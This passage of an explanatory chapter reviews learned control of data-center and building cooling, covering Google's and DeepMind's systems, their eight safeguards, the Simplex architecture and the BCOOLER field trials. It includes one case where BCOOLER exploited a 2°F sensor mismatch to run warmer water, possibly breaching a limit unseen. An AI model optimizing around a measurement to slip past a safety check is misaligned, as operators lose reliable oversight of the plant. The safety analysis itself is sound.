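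Gao's difficulty was that the parts of a cooling plant affect one another. A new temperature target for the air in front of the servers changes the load on the chillers, cooling towers, heat exchangers and pumps, and each machine's efficiency changes with its load. Perrow lists both feedback loops and interconnected subsystems among the features that make a system complex. Standard engineering formulas often gave large errors, and nobody could test every combination of settings on a working site.

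His neural network used 19 inputs, including the server load, the number of towers and chillers running, several water-temperature setpoints and the weather. It had five hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each layer multiplies the values *x* that it receives by a table of weights θ, then passes the results through a curve that keeps them between 0 and 1:

a = g(θx), where g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusted roughly 11,000 weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual PUE. The data were 184,435 samples taken at five-minute intervals, covering about two years of operation.

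The average error on test data was 0.004. That is 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1, but 4 percent of the 0.1 of overhead, the only part that better cooling can reduce. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because Gao shuffled the samples before setting 30 percent of them aside. About nine in ten test samples therefore had a training sample from five minutes earlier or later, when conditions were nearly the same. Errors grew above a PUE of 1.14, where he had few samples.

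The model was still useful. It predicted that raising two water-temperature setpoints by 3°F (1.7°C) would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Operators ran a site that way for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of earlier operation under similar conditions. The PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the towers ran alone, but not when the chillers ran too. When electrical work moved about 40 percent of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days, a team used simulations and its own experience to find settings that lowered the PUE by about 0.02.

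The model also helped local teams find natural-gas meters that were reporting in the wrong units, because the measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than predicted. The operators at Texas City had no comparable check on their false level reading.

Gao warned that accuracy might drop wherever data was scarce, and he left analysts and operators to judge each prediction. His network predicted only the PUE, so its output did not show whether an efficient setting would overheat the servers. He also noted that the PUE is a ratio and does not measure total energy use. For example, warmer air may make the servers' own fans work harder. Those fans count as computing equipment, so the PUE can improve while the building uses more energy.

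### Recommendations that people carried out

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind joined the project in 2016. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system built from ensembles, which are groups of neural networks whose predictions are combined. One ensemble predicted the average future PUE. Two more predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out settings that would break an operating limit. This check closed the most dangerous gap in Gao's model, but it relied on learned predictions.

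Evans and Gao reported a cut of up to 40 percent in cooling energy, which they equated with a 15 percent cut in overhead. If nothing else changed, cooling must have made up about three-eighths of the overhead at the test site (15 ÷ 40 = 0.375). At Google's 2013 average PUE of 1.12, a 15 percent cut in overhead would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save roughly 1.6 percent of the building's energy. VentureBeat later described the figure as a 15 percent cut in the PUE itself. That would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

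The 40 percent figure comes from comparing the same live data center with and without the recommendations. As evidence, Evans and Gao published a graph of one "typical day", on which the PUE dropped sharply after staff turned the recommendations on and rose again after they turned them off. This is a reasonable test of whether the system had an effect, since the equipment was the same throughout, but it is weak evidence of the saving over a year, because the graph covers one day and shows neither the weather nor the server load. Evans and Gao also made two different claims about the saving, that it was "up to" 40 percent and that the system achieved 40 percent consistently.

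DeepMind promised a publication explaining the method. It later published the algorithm of a related controller, but Google does not appear to have released the data behind the 40 percent claim. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, wrote that the claim had been criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They attributed the criticism to a 2018 paper by Google researchers that does not contain it, but the criticism is fair. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the figure the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that reported savings may offer little indication of what other operators can achieve.

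### Why operators wanted direct control

Operators learned from the recommendations, among other things, to spread the cooling load over more machines. This saves energy because the power a fan uses rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, but together they use a quarter of the power (2 × ½³ = ¼).

The operators said that carrying out the AI's advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). VentureBeat reported that Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said automation allowed finer adjustments at shorter intervals and with fewer mistakes.

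Every five minutes, the new system's cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks then predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software discarded actions that broke its safety constraints or whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent that action to the data center, where the local control system checked it against separate limits before carrying it out.

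Gamble and Gao wrote that the software chose among billions of possible actions. Just ten settings with ten possible values each would produce 10 billion combinations. Gamble and Gao did not list the actions, but they probably resembled the plant settings in Gao's 2014 model, such as water temperatures and the number of towers running. If so, this was supervisory control, and conventional control loops still moved the valves.

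Direct control removed a safeguard. Under the 2016 system, a person vetted every recommendation, using judgment that did not depend on the neural networks. After the change, operators supervised the system, but it acted without waiting for their approval.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao named eight mechanisms to replace and extend that human check. They gave the location of only some, so the table marks the other locations as unpublished. The last column assumes that the learned model is wrong but the sensors are right.

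| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | Location | If the learned model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Bad predictions in unfamiliar conditions | Cloud | Helps only if confidence drops |
| Two-layer verification | Unsafe commands | Cloud, then on site | Fixed limits on commands still work |
| Constant communication | A lost link | Cloud and site | Still works |
| Continuous monitoring | Trouble that develops after a command passes the checks | Unpublished | Works if it uses measured values |
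| Automatic failover | Continued AI control after a violation | Unpublished | Still works once monitoring detects a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes during a failover | Unpublished | Still works |
| Rules and heuristics | Loss of AI control | On site | Still works |
| Human override | Anything an operator notices | A person | Works if the operator notices in time |

*Uncertainty estimation.* The software calculates a level of confidence that each possible action is a good one. Gamble and Gao did not explain the calculation. A common method is to compare the predictions of several networks and treat differences as a sign of uncertainty. Aspen Technology's model confidence index served a similar purpose in the 1990s. Such measures can catch unusual conditions, but networks trained on the same misleading data may all make the same wrong prediction.

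In two-layer verification, the cloud software checks each chosen action against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system then checks it against its own. The local check could catch a command corrupted in transit or a mistake in the cloud's list of constraints. Limits on commands hold no matter how inaccurate the model is, but limits on later temperatures depend on predictions, which the cloud software gets from the neural networks.

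Constant communication makes a broken link obvious. Such a break could leave the equipment holding settings that the software chose for earlier weather or a smaller server load. The natural response would be to hand control to the local rules, although Gamble and Gao did not say what happens.

Continuous monitoring compares the plant's behavior with the safety constraints for as long as the AI is in control, because a command can pass every check and still lead to trouble, for instance if a pump fails a minute later.

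*Automatic failover.* If AI control violates a constraint, the system switches to what Gamble and Gao called a neutral state, which they did not define. Because the switch happens after the violation, the constraints have to be strict enough to leave time for recovery, and that time depends on how quickly the servers heat up.

A failover that abruptly changed pump speeds or started several chillers at once could itself upset the plant. A smooth, gradual transfer avoids this but takes longer.

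The *rules and heuristics* are the conventional on-site controls that previously ran the plant. In 2016 Evans and Gao criticized such rules because nobody can write one for every operating scenario. The task is easier for a backup, which only has to keep the servers cool and can waste energy doing it. However, a failover is most likely in unusual conditions, which the rules are least likely to cover.

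Operators can leave AI control whenever they choose, and their commands take precedence over the software's. Knowing when to do so is harder. Gamble and Gao reported that the software found methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than normal. An operator may not be able to tell an unexpected but sound method from a mistake. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983 about computers that weigh more factors than a person can.

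A bad sensor is a greater threat to the eight safeguards than a bad model, which most of them would survive. One false reading, like that of the drifting thermometer in the heated tank, could give the networks, the monitoring, the local rules and the operator the same wrong information. A site with thousands of sensors probably has others that would expose the fault, if software or a person compared them. Google has not said whether the monitoring or the backup has its own sensors.

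### A narrower range and larger savings

Google also restricted the software to a narrower range of operating conditions than the company might have allowed. Gamble and Gao described this as a trade-off between risk and reward, because some energy savings lay outside the range. They did not publish the limits or an estimate of the lost savings.

A narrow range keeps the neural networks close to conditions in their training data, where their predictions are most reliable. It also keeps the plant close to conditions that the local rules can handle, which makes a failover easier. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This would weaken both protections, so a good record inside the old range would be limited evidence about the new one.

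The reported savings rose from 12 percent when direct control began to about 30 percent nine months later. They were measured as the reduction in energy used per ton of cooling, compared with performance before AI control. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. A plant that went from 0.50 to 0.35 kilowatts per ton would have saved 30 percent. The 40 percent reported in 2016 used a different measure and baseline, so comparing it with this 30 percent does not show how much the narrower range reduced the savings.

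Gamble and Gao credited the improvement to experience. Their graph shows the number of training examples growing from about 12 million to more than 80 million. But it runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the average included winter results, when cooling is easier, only after the launch. Gao had found in 2014 that the heat and moisture in the outside air affected a site's PUE more than any other input he examined. Without knowing whether Google adjusted for the weather or added sites during those months, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

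### The Simplex architecture

Google's combination of learned software and a conventional backup is an example of a much older design. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a capable but untrusted one. The untrusted controller runs the plant as long as its actions leave the trusted one able to recover.

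*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories whose staff were afraid to change the software. In one example, a research department improved a product's yield and quality in a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted the improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. To demonstrate their architecture, Simplex, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software as it ran. The bugs could not degrade the control, because the system could return to the trusted software.

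They also described a way to prevent the sudden changes that Google's smooth transfer addresses. A new controller first receives live data and calculates its commands while the old one stays in control. The system switches over only after the new controller's output has settled.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the logic with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. A computer can safely use the fast program if it checks that the result is in order and runs the slow program whenever the check fails. Control is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a command to a valve is correct. Sha's solution was to check where the command would lead. If *R* is the set of conditions from which the trusted controller can bring the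 plant back, the rule is

accept command u in state x only if f(x, u) is in R

where f(x, u) is the state that the command would produce.

The heated tank described earlier shows what this rule requires. Its safety system shuts off the steam at 95°C. Suppose that the trusted controller can close the steam valve, but that heat left in the coil then warms the liquid by another 3 degrees. If the liquid can warm by 2 degrees a minute and the software checks it once a minute, the trusted controller has to take over by

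95 − 3 − 2 = 90°C

With a check every five minutes, it has to take over by

95 − 3 − 10 = 82°C

which is barely above the normal setpoint of 80°C. Infrequent checks thus use up most of the operating range. Google's software chose actions every five minutes, but continuous monitoring between those choices would avoid much of this cost.

Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Google's narrowed operating range may have had the same effect.

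Google's design has the parts of a Simplex system, but Google has not published evidence that it meets Sha's conditions. Sha wanted engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design assumes. Running the learned software in the cloud and the backup rules on site helps keep them separate. It is unknown whether the rules could recover from every state the learned controller might reach.

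A backup controller may not need to be proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. This approach would suit cooling rules that have worked for years but that nobody has formally verified.

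In the traditional form of Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently after a failover. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after it proposes something unsafe. Gamble and Gao did not say what had to happen before Google's software could resume control.

Researchers still recommend this pattern for learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning, and notes that engineers must design a separate switching rule for each system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lets the learned controller act only while it passes continuous checks, and keeps a verified controller ready to take over.

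### A separate experiment on the server floor

Other researchers at Google tested a different kind of learned control on the indoor part of the cooling system. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with dozens of air handling units on one server floor. Each unit normally had its own PID controller. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could do little while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software had to rebalance them.

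The experimental controller set every fan speed and water valve itself, every 30 seconds. It therefore replaced the PID loops. Its model was linear and far simpler than DeepMind's neural networks:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here *x* contains the temperatures and air pressures, *u* the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* the server load and incoming water temperature, which the controller can't change. The model uses the last two and a half minutes of readings. In the model, each place on the floor responds directly only to nearby units, which greatly reduces the number of weights to learn.

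The researchers filled in those weights with three hours of deliberate experiments. At each step the software changed every fan and valve by a random amount *v*, up to a fixed maximum, and kept the result within a safe range:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

The constraints in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) applied only to the controller's actions, which had to stay within a range based on past operation. A conference reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, asked whether anyone was also monitoring temperatures at critical points. The published paper does not answer the question.

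The model learned more from three hours of random changes than from a week of ordinary records, even though the week contained 56 times as much data. During that week, the PID controllers had kept the air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model trained on those records could learn that relationship and miss the effect of the fans and valves. Pavilion had faced the same problem in the 1990s and dealt with it by restricting what its networks could learn. Lazic and colleagues collected better data instead, which is practical only where a few hours of random adjustments are safe. Such adjustments were safe on a server floor but could be dangerous in a column full of hot hydrocarbons.

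Once trained, the controller used model-predictive control. It had firm limits on the range and speed of its actions, but temperature was only a target, with a penalty for missing it. It used the median of each local group of sensor readings so that one failed sensor with wildly wrong readings had little effect.

The researchers ran the controller for about a day and compared it with a week of PID control. They used a cost score that combined fan power and water use, and the PID controllers did better in mild conditions:

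| Incoming water | Server load | Cost score, PID | Cost score, learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

Jadhav and Liu cite this experiment as a 17.9 percent cost reduction, which matches the bottom row, but that row reports a score, not dollars. In dollars, the learned controller cost 6 percent less than the PID loops with the same kind of temperature target. A version that directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers cost about 9 percent less.

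These savings are promising but uncertain. The comparison uses only the roughly 74 percent of the data in which temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, so it leaves out the times when either controller was performing badly. The PID loops also held the temperature closer to its target. The tests mostly covered steady operation, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledged that longer use might require more exploration to cover rare conditions. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's system, but the paper does not include one. The clearest advantage may be faster setup, since existing methods typically took weeks to configure the cooling of a new server floor.

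### What Google has not published

Google has described its safeguards but has published no counts of operator overrides, automatic failovers or cooling incidents under AI control. Gamble and Gao wrote only that the system was working safely and dependably in "multiple" data centers.

Those counts would help to explain the good record. Frequent failovers followed by quick recoveries would suggest that the record owed much to the fallback. If failovers were rare, a narrow operating range or an easy task would be the more likely explanation. If operators often switched the controller off, its record would be good partly because it was not running when conditions were difficult. The public information is consistent with all of these possibilities. Small incidents may also have gone unreported, because a company has little reason to announce that a warm room slowed some of its servers for an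 hour.

Google has published little about the system recently. Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, discuss data-center efficiency and the choice of cooling methods without mentioning learned control. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* doesn't mention it either, but gives the company's average PUE for 2025 as 1.09, down from 1.12 in 2013. Newer buildings and equipment could account for that improvement. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) also omit the controller, though the products they credit with reducing emissions are ones that help other people do so, which would exclude an internal cooling system.

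Google may still be using the software, but outsiders do not know how many data centers it has controlled or for how long. They therefore cannot add up its operating experience as Perrow added up reactor-years.

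## Inside a published cooling controller: two building trials, 2021 to 2022

Google has not published the algorithm that cools its data centers, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related controller called BCOOLER. The paper covers how BCOOLER worked, how much energy it saved and much of what went wrong. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a company that supplies building management systems, at two sites. One was a chiller plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

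According to the paper, BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. Google built up its record in those data centers, which were easier to control than the trial buildings for two reasons. BCOOLER chose how many chillers and pumps to run, which the data-center software apparently did not, and the extra settings brought many more constraints. Demand for cooling also changes in a commercial building as people come and go, whereas in a Google data center it is fairly steady.

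### Is it reinforcement learning?

Researchers disagree about how to classify Google's data-center controller. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning in real use, but declines to count the data-center controller unless a public primary source shows that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

Gamble and Gao did not use the term "reinforcement learning" in 2018, and their description of the software would fit either label. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling, which had not built the system, called it reinforcement learning that month in *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018). *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's 40 percent saving as an example of applied reinforcement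 learning. Its writers were closer to the work, since several of them also built BCOOLER, but the 40 percent figure dates from 2016, when people still carried out the software's recommendations.

The labels "model-predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" overlap. Lazic and colleagues put the first in the title of their paper on the server-floor experiment, then called their program a reinforcement-learning agent. BCOOLER is also a borderline case. It chooses one action at a time, whereas a standard predictive controller plans a sequence of moves. For each action it considers, it predicts the energy use and the most extreme readings of the next 15 minutes. It then picks a good action, and it retrains every day on the results. Reinforcement-learning researchers call that cycle policy iteration. BCOOLER also tries some actions partly to learn from them.

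Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, come close to supplying the primary source that Rawat asks for. They called the core of BCOOLER a reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar" to Google's, though that word leaves some doubt. Whether the software experiments on the equipment matters more for a plant's safety than whether it is called reinforcement learning. BCOOLER did experiment, while Gamble and Gao did not mention any experiments.

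### From 50 readings to 12 settings

A chiller plant has two water loops. Chilled water carries heat out of the building to the chillers, and condenser water carries it from the chillers to the cooling towers. Every five minutes BCOOLER took in 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The team had picked these from 176 available readings.

The output was a set of 12 settings, including a water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Under this supervisory control, the building management system could alter any setting that failed its own safety checks, and conventional loops then adjusted the equipment.

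To judge a possible action, a neural network took the 50 readings and the 12 proposed settings and made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that particular readings would reach in that time. The team trained ten of these networks with the same structure but different random starting weights and a different order of data. The average of their predictions, μ, was the forecast. The standard deviation, σ, measured how much the networks disagreed, and the software treated it as a measure of uncertainty.

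The number of possible actions is large. Seven of the settings are continuous and five are whole numbers. With only four values for each continuous setting, the combinations come to

4⁷ × (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4) ≈ 7 million

BCOOLER had to choose settings within a minute, while its readings were fresh. As it built up combinations of settings, it discarded any that broke one of 59 constraints on actions, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most were close to the current settings, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.

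The software then checked the 24 constrained readings. Where a reading had an upper limit *u*, a candidate survived only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

Luo and colleagues set α to 1, so the networks' average prediction plus the spread had to stay within the limit. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C). A candidate with an average of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. A candidate with an average of 44.6°F and a spread of 0.6°F fails even though its average is below the limit, because the sum is 45.2°F.

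From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and spread. For example, action A might have a predicted power of 400 kilowatts with a spread of 10, and action B 390 kilowatts with a spread of 30. The sums are 410 and 420, so BCOOLER would choose A.

### Experiments on a working plant

BCOOLER explored in 5 percent of its decisions. It subtracted the spread from the predicted energy use instead of adding it, which favored actions with more uncertain predictions. In the example, A then scores 390 and B scores 360, so B is more attractive. The software drew an action at random, with lower scores more likely to be chosen. BCOOLER decided every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so it made about 14 exploratory decisions on each day it ran the plant.

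Without experiments, the networks would get data only on the actions they already rated highly, and their errors about the rest might never be corrected. The random changes on Google's server floor lasted three hours at the start, but BCOOLER's experiments continued for as long as it was in control. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote that software on a live plant has to explore cautiously to avoid, for example, overheating a critical facility. The schedule also had to be negotiated, because the owners often wanted the savings sooner.

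An exploratory action still had to satisfy the constraints on actions and pass the filter for the 24 readings. Uncertainty about whether an action would break a temperature limit therefore always counted against it, and only uncertainty about energy use could count in its favor. If the networks' predictions about the limits were correct, an experiment could at worst waste some electricity.

### What the software could guarantee

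BCOOLER deleted every candidate action that broke a constraint on actions, so those constraints were always met. Constraints on later readings could still be violated, because the readings also depended on things BCOOLER did not control, such as the weather, the number of people in the building, and changes in a chiller's performance. Luo and colleagues considered penalizing violations, as Lazic and colleagues had done, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values. They settled for a filter that works if the predictions are right, and allowed for small violations.

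The filter's margin was modest. If the networks' errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an action at the edge of the filter would break the limit about one time in six. The search could raise the real risk. Warmer chilled water usually saves energy, so the lowest-energy action that passes the filter is often close to the limit, and among 100,000 candidates there may well be one whose temperature the networks underestimate.

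Predictions also extended only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for some decisions. To protect the chillers, one constraint kept them from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so deciding to stop one requires predicting whether the others can carry the load for two hours. The team moved this decision from the neural networks to hand-written rules. BCOOLER did not control the order in which the chillers start, which the plant could change only every few weeks.

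The learned part of BCOOLER thus handled only settings that needed 5 to 15 minutes of foresight. This gives some support to the idea that learned controllers have a good record because people gave them easy jobs, even within a single plant. Several of the same researchers later tried learned control of the slower decisions. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) divided the actions among several learned agents according to how often each action could change. Their system saved energy and kept the chillers within safe bounds, but only in a simulated plant.

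### The alternating-day trials

Each trial lasted about three months. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional control system ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of use. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's settings could still affect the results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

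BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the conventional system at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9 percent to the university and the 13 percent to the mixed-use building, based only on the order in which Luo and colleagues mentioned the sites. Trane had tuned the conventional system before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger.

This is much better evidence than the one-day graph that DeepMind published in 2016, but the cause of the savings is still partly unclear. At one site the savings grew between July and November 2021, and Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to more training data, software fixes they made during the trial, or cooler fall weather. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines ran near full capacity and the controller had fewer options. A plant in that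 state also has the least spare capacity to make up for a controller's mistake.

Luo and colleagues also compared how often each controller kept the 24 constrained readings within their limits during one of the trials. BCOOLER did so most of the time, about as often as the conventional system, so it did not save energy by violating the limits much more often. These rates do not show how far a reading strayed or for how long. Because people had set some limits too tight, both controllers broke them, so many violations probably meant slightly warm water and no danger to anyone.

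The trials were also short. The learned controller ran on alternate days for three months, or about 45 days at each site and roughly a quarter of a plant-year in total. Perrow thought 35 reactor-years too few to judge large nuclear plants, and a quarter of a plant-year could reveal only very frequent problems. Even this much testing was unusual, as Luo and colleagues found only a few earlier tests in real buildings, including one in a single office room and one on an office floor. Four years later, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) still concluded that the algorithms had advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

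### Networks that ignored the settings

The early networks often ignored the proposed settings completely, so they predicted the same result for every candidate action, which would have made control impossible. The team had started with less than a year of records from the conventional system, whose fixed rules had kept many of the settings the same throughout. A network could therefore predict those records quite well from the other readings alone.

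The same flaw could disable the filter. If a network's temperature forecast doesn't depend on the settings, the filter either accepts all the candidates or rejects them all. Ten networks with this flaw might also make similar forecasts, so the spread would give little warning.

The team could not see the problem in ordinary accuracy scores, so it wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. To test whether a model had learned this, the team took one moment from the records, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the change in predicted energy with the change the engineers expected. The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships, and relied mainly on the combined score to decide whether to deploy a new model. Pavilion had used similar knowledge in the 1990s, but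 built it into the training.

To fix the networks, the researchers gave each group of predictions only the inputs that mattered to it, accepting larger average errors. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team discarded the conventional system's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's time in control, although there was only about a tenth as much of it. As a result, the training data no longer included any unusual weather or equipment trouble that appeared only in the older records.

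Developers still run into this problem. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator of hotel cooling that they built from operating records. For some units, it reproduced the correlation between open cooling valves and hot rooms. As with the heated tank, a controller trained on that simulator could learn the effect backwards and close a valve to cool a room. Ali and colleagues abandoned the simulator and now train directly on the records, which they regard as always correct about cause and effect. BCOOLER's early networks give reason to doubt this, because a model can still learn the wrong effect from accurate records if nearly all the actions in them followed a fixed rule. The hotel controller has not yet been tested on this because it runs in shadow mode, which means it calculates settings for 104 units but the building does not apply them.

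### Conflicting limits and missing ones

Building managers had never needed to write their limits as inequalities. They could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Long discussions with them and with Trane produced the 59 constraints on actions and the 24 on readings. Some were complicated; the limit on one temperature was a formula with six other values, some of them live measurements and others numbers that the manager could change.

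A gap in the list of constraints matters more for an optimizer than for a fixed set of rules. The conventional system repeats a few familiar combinations of settings, so it may never reach a situation the list omits. BCOOLER searched 100,000 combinations for the one that would use the least energy, and it could choose any that the list permitted. Constraints written in advance are therefore a weak defense against Perrow's system accidents, and they help mainly by keeping the plant in familiar conditions.

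Other constraints contradicted each other. For example, one rule might limit each change in a chiller's setpoint to 1°F, while another requires a setpoint of 44°F or less whenever the load is high. If the load becomes high while the setpoint is 48°F, no setting satisfies both rules. In such cases BCOOLER produced no action, and the team had to work out with Trane which constraints were necessary.

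The researchers also compared the two controllers and found that some constraints were too strict. Several times the conventional system had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, so the researchers relaxed the constraint. This is sensible, because long use of an action is evidence that it is safe. But that evidence applies to the action combined with the conventional system's other settings, and BCOOLER could combine it with different ones.

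### Bad readings

Some of the sensors at the first site had missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, or readings that never changed. Others reported in different units from the constraints, which can make a limit ineffective. If a limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, the water could reach 113°F before the software detected a violation.

Automatic checks caught many of these faults while BCOOLER was running. When a reading was briefly missing, the software filled the gap with an earlier one. People found other faults only because they were watching BCOOLER closely, or because the plant had stopped accepting its commands.

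Drift is harder to detect because each reading looks normal. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), which describes climate control at more than 30 indoor-agriculture facilities, reports that drifting sensors degraded control more than any weakness in the algorithm, and that false alarms from drift became the leading maintenance problem in the first year.

### Setting 47°F to get 45°F

At one of the BCOOLER sites, two temperature sensors that should have agreed differed by 2°F. One was inside a chiller, which used it to hold its setpoint. The other measured the water in the common supply pipe, and its reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply sensor read only 43°F. To save energy, BCOOLER aimed for the warmest supply water the limit allowed, and it learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47°F and get a supply reading of 45°F.

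Luo and colleagues counted this among BCOOLER's improvements. Whether it was an improvement depends on which sensor was wrong, and they did not identify it. The table assumes that one sensor was off by the full 2°F, the other was correct, and the setpoint stays at 47°F.

| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | Supply sensor reads 2°F low |
|---|---|---|
| Actual water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |
| Supply reading | 45°F | 45°F |
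| Is the water really within the limit? | Yes | No |
| Actual temperature after recalibration | 47°F | 47°F |
| Supply reading after recalibration | 47°F | 47°F |

BCOOLER's saving was real if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the supply sensor was wrong instead, BCOOLER was breaking the limit by 2°F, and neither the filter nor an automatic check on that reading could have detected the violation. This would be a small common-cause failure, because the networks and the safety check relied on the same instrument.

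The last two rows are inference. Luo and colleagues saw readings jump when technicians recalibrated some chiller sensors, but they reported no trouble as a result. Suppose a technician corrects a chiller sensor that had been reading high. At a setpoint of 47°F, the chiller now holds the water at a true 47°F, which is above the limit, although nobody has touched the controller. The networks have learned that this setpoint gives a supply reading of 45°F, so the filter may keep accepting it. Each day adds at most 288 examples to the thousands from before the repair, so daily retraining might take some time to correct the error. The networks might adapt sooner if their inputs included the new supply temperature.

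If the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the operator would have seen the same jump from 45 to 47°F after its repair, but the water temperature would not have changed. The repair would only have revealed an existing violation.

A 2°F difference matters little in a building, and the correct supply reading would probably prompt a person or an automatic check to return control to the conventional system. The new connection between maintenance and control matters more. A conventional system with a fixed setpoint of 45°F would have wasted some energy, but if the chiller's sensor was wrong, it would also have kept the water 2°F below the limit. After a repair, the water would have been exactly at the limit. BCOOLER had removed that accidental margin, so a routine repair could push the plant past the limit. In Perrow's terms, the optimization made the plant more tightly coupled and added an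 interaction the technician had no reason to expect. A plant could guard against this by treating recalibration as a change that needs review, and by switching the learned controller off until someone has checked its predictions against the corrected sensor.

Mismatched sensors can also hurt a learned controller. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home trial in which the software measured the temperature of the air returning to the cooling system, while the thermostat used its own, coarser sensor. The thermostat often stopped the equipment early, so the software learned from misleading data about the effects of its settings.

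### Who could take control back

The conventional system controlled each plant by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but they took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to accept them.

Control returned automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a tolerable amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept BCOOLER from producing any action. Either Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also disable it by hand, without the other's agreement, if its settings made them uncomfortable. Only Trane could restart it. Luo and colleagues stated this restart rule for manual shutdowns, and it presumably applied to automatic ones too.

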